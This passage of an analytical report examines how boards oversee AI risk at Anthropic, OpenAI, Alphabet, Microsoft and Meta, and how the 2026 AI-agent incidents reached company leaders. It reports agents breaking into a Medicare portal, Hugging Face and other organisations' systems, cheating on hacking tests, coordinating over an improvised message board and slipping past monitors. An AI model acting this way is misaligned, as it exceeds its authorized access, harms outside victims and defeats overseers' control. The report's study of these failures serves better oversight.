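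The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceding that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast" and arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the change makes a director's job harder. A director who learned that safeguards had fallen behind could previously point to a written rule and ask why training was continuing. Now the director receives management's explanation of why the benefits justify the risks, and has to win an argument with people who know far more about the model.

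### What a director would learn from a report

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The policy then in force required a detailed case about such risks once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore wrote the report without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

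A director who heard only the determination would know about as much as the invented company's directors did after reading "All models are below threshold." The caveat is far more useful because it gives the director reason to ask who made the judgment, who disagreed and what evidence would have changed the answer. The announcement doesn't include a measure of how close the model came to the threshold. The published document was also an "external-facing version", so a director who wanted the full account would have to ask for the internal one.

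In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. An internal report had recorded these gaps. Anthropic concluded that they posed little risk, though it was judging its own work.

A Risk Report must now include test results, the safeguards in place and how well they work, the remaining danger, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. It must also cover missed safety goals and noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. This would give directors most of what they need, but the policy doesn't require a named owner or due date for each repair, and the people writing the report decide which departures are noteworthy. The policy also mostly calls for arguments that a model is safe enough, so directors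 may have no fixed number to compare with a test score. Executives have normally made their decision by the time of the report, so it doesn't have to include a request for the directors to make one.

### The dispute over the risk officer

Anthropic received the top score for an executive risk officer in SaferAI's study because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. But SaferAI could not tell whether the officer makes release decisions or checks them independently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy largely settles the question. The officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models and, with the chief executive, makes "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

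The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and receives reports of rule violations. One person can't do all of this well. Suppose the officer at the invented company approves the new model after deciding the two overdue repairs can wait. A month later an employee reports that the release broke the policy. The officer has to judge a complaint about their own decision, and upholding it would mean admitting a mistake that might have put people in danger. Even an honest officer will tend to remember the reasons for the original decision better than the reasons against it. This is why Campos and colleagues want risk officers to advise and challenge but not to decide.

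Anthropic's arrangement has some merit because an officer whose approval is necessary can refuse to give it, whereas a chief executive can ignore an adviser. This advantage depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, which the policy doesn't specify. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer shares responsibility for the decision without being able to prevent it.

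Anthropic's policy doesn't explain why it combines these roles, but it contains some protections. Employees can take a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, and so could find that the officer followed the procedures even when approving a release that should not have happened. A separate executive or internal auditor who takes no part in release decisions and reports on them to the board would be a better safeguard.

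### A real check or an untested one

The case for the trust rests on its existing powers. The trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, and Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills. But the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention this committee, so the policy gives it no defined role in release decisions.

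Some people doubt that the trust would use its powers against the company's leaders. One commenter on the original policy thought the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice, but argued that the directors of a public benefit corporation could dismiss a chief executive for the public's sake and win in court. The trust's best-known acts so far are appointments, which required little sacrifice from the company. A real test would be a case where the trust or its directors opposed a profitable release.

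The trust seems to be a long-term check on who oversees Anthropic, but only a weak check on any single release. Replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to object to a model that may launch next week, and Gadinis notes that the trust can't determine the directors' everyday decisions. Requesting an outside review is quicker, but it doesn't delay the release.

### What the stock market listing changes

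The listing adds commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. A long pause would leave it paying for computers that earned less. It can afford a short pause because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and the offering raised a further $81 billion, most of which went to the company.

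Investors have little power to demand a faster release, and the prospectus warns them that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But they can sue more easily than before, because Delaware's statute lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation who together hold $2 million of stock claim that directors failed to balance profit against the public purpose. Investors could sue because they think the company is too cautious or because they think it is reckless. Thousands of new shareholders can also bring Caremark claims, which gives directors a stronger reason to keep good records of what they learned about safety.

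The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules now apply to Anthropic too. Information about a safety failure serious enough to affect the share price should pass through the controls that its chief executive and chief financial officer certify, but nobody has to certify a Risk Report. Gadinis still expects investors' questions to make the company more open.

A smaller problem is the independence of outside reviewers, who could acquire a stake in Anthropic through an ordinary pension if index funds buy its shares. The policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest but doesn't specify whether shares held through a fund count.

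On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a stronger promise than the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which only leaves Anthropic free to pause. Directors who wanted to hold him to it could ask for a change to the policy, which the board can approve. But under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The new rule would bind both of them, and the directors would first have to persuade them to propose it.

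## Board oversight at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta have many businesses besides AI, so AI risk competes for their boards' time with antitrust cases, data breaches and quarterly earnings. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly avoid the subject, because their companies do little besides build AI. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold enough votes to overrule all the other shareholders.

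### Which directors oversee AI

Alphabet's full board of ten directors, seven of them independent, oversees AI. The board regularly discusses AI strategy at its meetings and met eight times in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once before the end of the year. The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed".

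The new committee has strong powers. It receives regular updates from management, can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, and has full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. But its members have little time. The same three directors make up the audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025, and one of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee and is president of the software company Salesforce. The phrase "as needed" also doesn't specify who decides when the committee should look at AI. If managers decide, the committee's members depend on them much as Boeing's directors depended on theirs.

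Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, oversees the teams responsible for content policy and responsible AI development. Management gives the directors a company-wide risk assessment every year. The board's description of its AI oversight includes weighing risks before a release, but it doesn't name the executive who makes the final decision or include a requirement to tell the directors first.

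Meta (2026) told shareholders that its board would stay focused on AI, including the development of frontier models. In 2025 it reorganised its committees, creating one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy. The audit and privacy committee oversees accounting, the privacy program, and product and regulatory compliance.

Microsoft assigns oversight of AI to at least one board committee, according to a group of investors who asked Alphabet to do the same. The committee is probably the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which Microsoft says oversees corporate social responsibility and reviews the company's policies and performance with management.

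The companies' safety frameworks seem to add little about directors. At least two of the three companies scored low on having a board risk committee in SaferAI's study.

| Company | Who on the board oversees AI | Who controls most votes | AI proposals on recent shareholder ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full board; risk committee "as needed" | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | Board oversight, misinformation and data use (June 2026) |
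| Microsoft | At least one committee | Nobody | Censorship risks and data use (December 2025) |
| Meta | Full board; audit and privacy committee for data use | Mark Zuckerberg | Data use (May 2026) |

### The 2019 order against Facebook

Meta has worked under a far more detailed reporting system for privacy. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had misled users about how much of their data it shared with outside apps. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that settlement, partly by letting financial considerations affect how it enforced its data rules against app developers. The company paid $5 billion, about 23% of its 2018 profit, and accepted a new order that took effect in April 2020.

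Three commissioners approved the settlement and two dissented. The majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, explained how the reporting would work:

1. Before launching or changing a product, staff assess the privacy risks. They record the safeguards they chose and any others that would have reduced the risk but that the company didn't adopt.
2. Compliance officers combine these records into a quarterly report for the chief executive and an independent outside assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.
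3. Staff who carry out the privacy program certify internally that the company has met each requirement.
4. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the program, and every year that it is following the whole order.
5. Every quarter, management briefs a privacy committee of independent directors. The committee also meets the assessor without management present.

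Anyone who signs a false certification can face civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC's announcement. Only the privacy committee can remove the compliance officers, so a chief executive can't dismiss one for refusing to sign.

These rules would have helped the directors of the invented AI company. The assessor could have told them privately about the two overdue repairs, and the records would have shown which stronger safeguards management had considered and rejected. Few reports to boards list rejected safeguards, but this may be the most useful information, because it lets directors question decisions they would otherwise not know about.

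If someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days, and again every 30 days until it has resolved the incident. The commissioners' statement doesn't list the board's privacy committee as a recipient of these reports, so its members may have to wait for a quarterly briefing to learn of an incident.

Facebook's *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) promised that the process "stops at the desk of our CEO". Its *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) claimed that the agreement had already changed how the company built products.

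The privacy committee's role may since have become less distinct. An FTC fact sheet describes a committee with the "sole focus" of overseeing privacy, but Meta's present committee also oversees accounting and product compliance, so it must divide its attention. Whether Meta may combine these duties depends on the exact wording of the order, not on the fact sheet.

### What followed the order

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken both the 2012 settlement and the 2020 order by giving app developers access to users' data, in some cases until mid-2020, after promising to cut it off. The outside assessor had also found several gaps in Meta's privacy program, which the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public, according to JD Supra.

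The order required Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to certify the program every quarter. The assessor's findings gave the FTC much more information than a certification could. They don't prove that any certification was false, because a program can meet an order's requirements and still have weaknesses.

The FTC voted 3–0 to begin tightening the order. It sought new restrictions on Meta but no penalties for the people who had signed. One proposed change would require Meta to report when it violates its commitments. New York's financial regulator had already fixed a similar fault in its cybersecurity rule.

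Meta's lawyer said at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations, according to a transcript published by the FTC (2024). He also argued that the agency had no power to change the order in this way. The FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* relies on a law that lets the agency modify orders when conditions have changed or the public interest requires it.

That dispute has delayed any decision on the allegations. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to stop the FTC while Meta appealed (Fortune, 2024). But a later ruling let Meta argue again that only a federal court could revise the settlement (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government opposed Meta's renewed request in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction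 on November 12 (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026).

Shareholders sued Meta's directors under Delaware's duty of oversight. They alleged that the board had failed to stop repeated privacy violations, including the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained millions of users' data. They also claimed that the directors had agreed to Meta's $5 billion settlement with the FTC to protect chief executive Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025).

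The court never ruled on that claim. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, but the case settled after one day of testimony in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The settlement was $190 million, less than 3% of the amount sought, and spared Zuckerberg from testifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

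Insurers pay the money to Meta, as they did in the Boeing case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring and make it harder to retaliate against employees who point out privacy problems. A new code of conduct for directors covers conflicts of interest and compliance with the law. The employee protection may matter most for reporting, because the committee and the assessor both depend on people being willing to speak up.

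Meta itself has faced much larger bills. In August 2026 a court approved its settlement with 29 states over harm to children, which included about $459 million for claims tied to Cambridge Analytica (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, 2026). In October a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over false statements about its privacy practices (Salvatore, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, 2026). Zuckerberg bears part of such costs as a large shareholder, which gives him a personal stake that most chief executives lack, but he also has more power than most to decide that a risk is worth taking.

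### Founders who control the votes

A board can hardly threaten to dismiss a chief executive whose votes decide who its directors are. Directors can still ask for documents, object and resign, but a founder who disagrees with them can usually replace them.

Page and Brin hold Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each. They own about 11% of the voting shares but control 52.7% of the votes (27.4% for Page and 25.3% for Brin). Neither is chief executive, but Alphabet's shareholders can remove directors with or without cause, so if the two voted together, they could remove a risk committee member who had tried to block a release.

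Founder control can also help safety, because it lets a founder delay a profitable model without fearing that impatient investors will replace them. But the outcome depends on the founder's judgment, and a committee can do little if that judgment is poor.

The FTC tried to reduce this problem at Facebook. An independent nominating committee appoints the members of the privacy committee, and removing them for their good-faith work there takes two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg controlled. A founder with 60% of the votes, for example, would need about one in six of the remaining votes, which is a real obstacle but not a very high one. It is less clear that the rule would protect a director whom the founder declined to re-elect at the next annual meeting.

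The two dissenting commissioners objected that the order left Zuckerberg with power over the board and that the FTC should have investigated further before deciding not to name him as a defendant. Simons and colleagues replied that this put "optics over substance". They argued that the certifications and reports would make it hard for Zuckerberg to override privacy concerns or "claim plausible deniability". They also thought it unrealistic to expect a court to remove him or take away much of his voting power.

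Certification has an advantage over a committee when a founder controls most of the votes. The founder can outvote directors, but knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime no matter how many votes they hold. The risk of prosecution also gives the founder a reason to demand accurate information from managers before signing.

But the signature makes Zuckerberg answerable only for whether the certification is honest. He could truthfully certify that staff had assessed a risk, recorded a safer alternative and briefed the committee, and still launch the product. As under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, prosecutors would also have to show that he knew a certification was false, and he could use his subordinates' internal certificates to help argue that he had relied on his staff.

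Extending this system to AI would probably take a new law. The FTC majority conceded that a court was unlikely to have ordered any changes to Facebook's governance, because the agency could not prove that the board's structure was illegal. Facebook agreed to the changes in negotiations, after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier settlement. A regulator using the same approach for AI might have to wait until a company did something wrong.

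### Shareholder proposals on AI

In 2026, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors asked Alphabet to add AI to its audit committee's charter. The committee would have overseen the responsible development of AI and the risks to users' human rights, and discussed significant matters with the full board. The investors complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters while spending heavily on AI.

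Alphabet replied that its full board already oversees AI, so that every director is accountable. It argued that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change, and that its directors have unmatched technical expertise. It also pointed to its published AI principles and its annual report on responsible AI.

The argument for full-board oversight is reasonable for strategy, since AI affects almost everything Alphabet does, but weaker for safety. The full board includes Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while the audit committee consists only of independent directors. Independent directors meet without management at regular board meetings, but no committee has a standing duty to put a dangerous test result on the agenda, so even directors with the expertise to understand such a result may never see it.

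Only 3.73% of the votes supported the proposal. The founders, Page and Brin, hold a majority of the votes, so the raw figures understate support among other shareholders. The last column below shows estimated support among those shareholders, assuming that Page and Brin opposed each proposal and that every share was voted. If some of the other shareholders didn't vote, support among those who did was higher than the estimate.

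| Proposal at Alphabet's 2026 meeting | Share of all votes | Estimated share of non-founder votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 8% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 20% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 12.21% | 26% |
| One vote per share | 31.10% | 66% |

Most shareholders other than Alphabet's founders also rejected the request for AI oversight, so it would have failed even without the founders' votes. These shareholders may have accepted Alphabet's argument, or thought that adding a line to a charter would change little. But a proposal to give every share one vote would probably have passed if the founders hadn't opposed it.

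In May 2026, Meta's investors voted on a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, an advocacy group, about how the company oversees the data used for AI. According to the research service Boardroom Alpha, Meta answered that its audit and privacy committee already provides oversight and that another report would be redundant. Microsoft's shareholders also considered a report on AI data use and one on the risks of censorship in generative AI (Microsoft, 2025).

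The proposals at Meta and Microsoft were requests for more reporting, not for a change in what the directors receive. Alphabet's proposal came closer to addressing the problem, but it left the audit committee to decide which matters were significant without specifying what managers had to tell the committee. A more useful proposal would require managers to inform the risk committee before releasing any model that has crossed a danger threshold.

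## How the incidents of 2026 reached company leaders

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed outside computer systems without permission. These incidents are better evidence of how well internal reporting works than charters and policies are, because their dates show how long real warnings took to reach company leaders.

Bad news can be delayed at three stages. Detection is slow when nobody at the company notices the problem. Escalation is slow when staff notice it but the news doesn't reach the people who could act on it. Disclosure is slow when those people know but don't tell the victims, the authorities or the public. A duty to inform company leaders can speed up escalation, but not detection or disclosure.

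### The dates

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during similar tests.

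| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | June 18 | July 11–13 | From April |
| Company found it | By August 12 | July 20 | July 23–24 |
| Executives knew | Not public | Not public | Unclear |
| Board knew | Not public | By July 24 | Unclear |
| Victims told | September 10 | July 20 | July 27 |
| Authorities told | September 10 | Not public | Unclear |
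| Public told | September 23 | July 21 | July 30 |

Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had an incident in May. The gap of about four months doesn't show whether Google was slow to notice the incident, tell its executives or tell anyone else.

The rows about executives and directors have the most gaps. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that teams "reported regularly throughout the incident response to executive leadership", but it doesn't date the first of those reports. On July 24 the company said that its board's safety committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune (2026), so at least some directors knew by then.

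Investigators may yet fill in the missing dates. On August 4, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines "OpenAI" to include its officers and board members. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), 29 members of the House asked which protocols determine when OpenAI must escalate such an incident to its leadership, and whether staff had followed them. Casar (2026) wrote again in September to complain about OpenAI's reply and listed nine unanswered questions, which did not include the one about escalation.

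### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it detected the incidents. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened. The victims then learned of the incidents within three days and the public within six.

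The breaches were hard to find by chance. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were affected. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. But searching all the runs took Anthropic only about a day, so it could presumably have found the April breach much earlier if anyone had thought to look.

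A duty to inform the directors wouldn't have helped, because nobody had anything to tell them. A director could usefully have asked how the company would know if a model got out, but a competitor's public admission prompted the search.

The Medicare breach was also discovered in old records, when OpenAI reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time, so detection took up to 54 days.

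### The alerts before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack also looks at first like a detection failure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. By the time OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

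However, OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier occasions on which its staff saw that something was wrong:

- **May 26, 46 days before the breach.** An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and instances of internet access that the rules didn't allow.
- **June 27, 14 days before.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
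- **July 5, six days before.** Another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared password and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

Casar's letter says that evaluations were allowed to continue in each case. That is a little harsh about July 5, when OpenAI shut down the server and tried to repair the weakness. But the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

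The clearest case of slow escalation in any of the incidents involved the message board. Responders knew about it on June 27, but OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". So for at least eight days, what the responders knew didn't reach those leaders.

The information stopped well below board level, though. The "leaders" in that sentence ran incident response, and even when a law entitles directors to reports, those reports can't include facts that the company's own security managers don't have. The on-call staff's calm was also understandable, because an agent scanning a network during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working.

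An outside review provides little information about how the incidents reached company leaders. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. METR says its transcripts focused on July 7–13, while according to Casar's letter, the reviewers could examine the period from June 26 to July 13 and had six days of supervised access. On either account, they couldn't study the sighting in May or the days in which OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

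### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after its own security team had documented it. It sent an email at 2:42 in the morning to a public address for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so escalation was slow inside the government too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23, US time, after speaking to Altman, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*. That was 97 days after the breach.

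Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He explained that the company had wanted more facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

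The 29-day delay was slow disclosure if senior executives knew in mid-August and chose to wait, but it was mostly slow escalation if the security team kept the finding to itself for three weeks. Kwon's explanation suggests a deliberate wait, but nobody outside the company can be sure without knowing when executives heard about the finding.

OpenAI's correspondence with Congress raises the same doubt. The House members had asked how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed. OpenAI replied on August 31. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach 19 days earlier, and the company told Australia ten days after the reply. According to Casar, a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The people who drafted the reply may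 not have known about the Medicare incident, which would be a failure of escalation, or they may have known and left it out, which would be a failure of disclosure.

OpenAI disclosed its link to the Hugging Face attack much faster, telling the company on the day it discovered the link and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, whereas nobody was looking in the Medicare case. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026).

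### New rules for monitoring and escalation

OpenAI's largest change is in detection. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of more of the models it is training and testing, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

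The rule for responding to a page is more important for escalation. Teams that receive a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27 the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it, because the suspicious activity was real and they couldn't have shown otherwise. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut down tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

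Other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it in August. The company was still developing its list of behaviours that require escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents. It also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The plan sets no condition under which staff must tell the chief executive or the directors. It mentions the board's safety committee only as overseeing the company's practices in general.

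After the Medicare breach, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon said the company would support laws requiring breach reporting.

Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and reorganised, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic changed what it tells its directors. It has promised to notify the board promptly of confirmed reports from employees, but a breach that a team discovers while searching old logs may not count as such a report.

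New rules also depend on staff being willing to report problems. By early October, OpenAI had fired safety staff who took part in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Even if the company had good grounds for the firings, colleagues who find the next problem may hesitate to report it.

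### Whether a quarterly report would have helped

According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the agents took their first credentials from Hugging Face's systems about three days after they got back onto the internet, and did much of the damage within 13 hours. Periodic reports are too slow for an attack like this. If OpenAI reported to its directors only at the end of each calendar quarter, they would have learned about the Hugging Face attack on September 30, 72 days after the company traced it. They would have learned about the Medicare incident on the same day, 20 days after the Australian government received its email and a week after the public found out.

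A report on June 30 might have done more good. Staff had noticed the internet access in May and investigated the June 27 alert, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still 11 days away. But the on-call staff had just decided that the alert didn't justify stopping a test, so they were unlikely to think it worth reporting to directors. It would have reached the board only if the report had to count every time a model left its authorized boundary, however minor the incident seemed. The House members requested a similar count in August, and Casar complained that OpenAI never supplied it. A rising count might have alarmed directors even if staff had explained away each case.

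Directors would have had even more time to act on an earlier warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Times, which saw the messages, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

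If that account is right, the concerns reached the executives, who then made a bad decision. A board that heard about the exchange in the spring could have paid for better monitoring or slowed the tests. Marcus thinks the board should be liable if it now does nothing, but Delaware law would require proof of bad faith. It isn't public whether any director saw the emails. The officers may be more exposed to liability under the McDonald's ruling.

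California's quarterly reporting requirement probably didn't cover these emails, because they went straight to executives instead of through the anonymous channel. The executives who had turned the two employees down could therefore also decide whether to tell the directors about the warning.

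## The White House Accord and its board committees

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement under which safety teams and auditors would report to a committee of each company's board. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

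### The four layers

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone repairs any faults
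3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated"

The promise about the board goes further than California's law, under which directors receive only employees' warnings, and the EU's code, which requires only assurance that a company's processes and safeguards are adequate. The committee is supposed to hear from the people who run the controls, so executives would not be its only source of information.

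The main weakness in the wording is the phrase "operating as intended", which appears in the promises about both the internal team and the outside auditor. The company decides what it intends. If it designs a monitor to read one in ten of its agents' sessions, an auditor can truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even though nobody reads the other nine. The committee would learn that the control was too weak only if an auditor went beyond checking whether it worked as intended.

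### One fault on its way to the board

Suppose the invented company is running a hacking test, and one night an AI agent uses a shared software server to reach the internet. A monitor raises an alert. The engineer on call blocks the address the agent contacted and closes the alert as contained.

Two weeks later the internal team reviews a sample of closed alerts and finds three more from the same server. It concludes that blocking addresses won't solve the problem and gives the server's owner 14 days to remove a shared password. The owner misses the deadline. The next month an outside evaluator breaks out of the test environment through the same server in an afternoon.

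The board committee now receives three reports. The engineers report four contained alerts, the internal team reports one overdue repair, and the evaluator reports that an agent can still get out. A director might overlook either of the first two, but anyone who reads all three can see that the containment failed. The committee asks management to stop the hacking tests until the evaluator has tried again to get an agent out and failed.

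The fault could easily have gone unreported to the committee. After a similar alert in June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. An internal team that checked only whether the monitor had raised an alert would have concluded that the monitor was working as intended. An evaluator hired to test the model's knowledge of biology would never have tried the server. And the committee might not have met for months.

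### What the text leaves open

The accord doesn't specify how often the committee must receive reports, and it has no rule for urgent cases. One report a year would arguably meet the requirement, even if the company released three models in that time.

The accord also doesn't define "independent". The company will presumably pay its outside auditor, so the auditor's independence depends largely on who can hire and dismiss it, and the accord doesn't give the committee that power. The accord doesn't adopt the stock exchange rules on independent directors either, and at Alphabet and Meta even a director who met those rules would need the founders' consent to hold the seat.

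The committee's powers are just as unclear. It must ensure that the company repairs faults, but the accord doesn't say that the committee can delay a release, halt training or pay for a repair. OpenAI's agreement with California allows the company's safety committee to halt a release. Unless a company gives its committee similar authority, managers could refuse the request to stop the hacking tests, and the committee would have to take the matter to the full board.

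The accord also doesn't require a company to publish anything, including its auditor's name, although one of its stated aims is to give the public confidence in the technology. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so readers might not be able to compare the companies' results even if they were public.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Company lawyers may therefore prefer standards too general to look like an agreement to slow down.

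### The December deadlines

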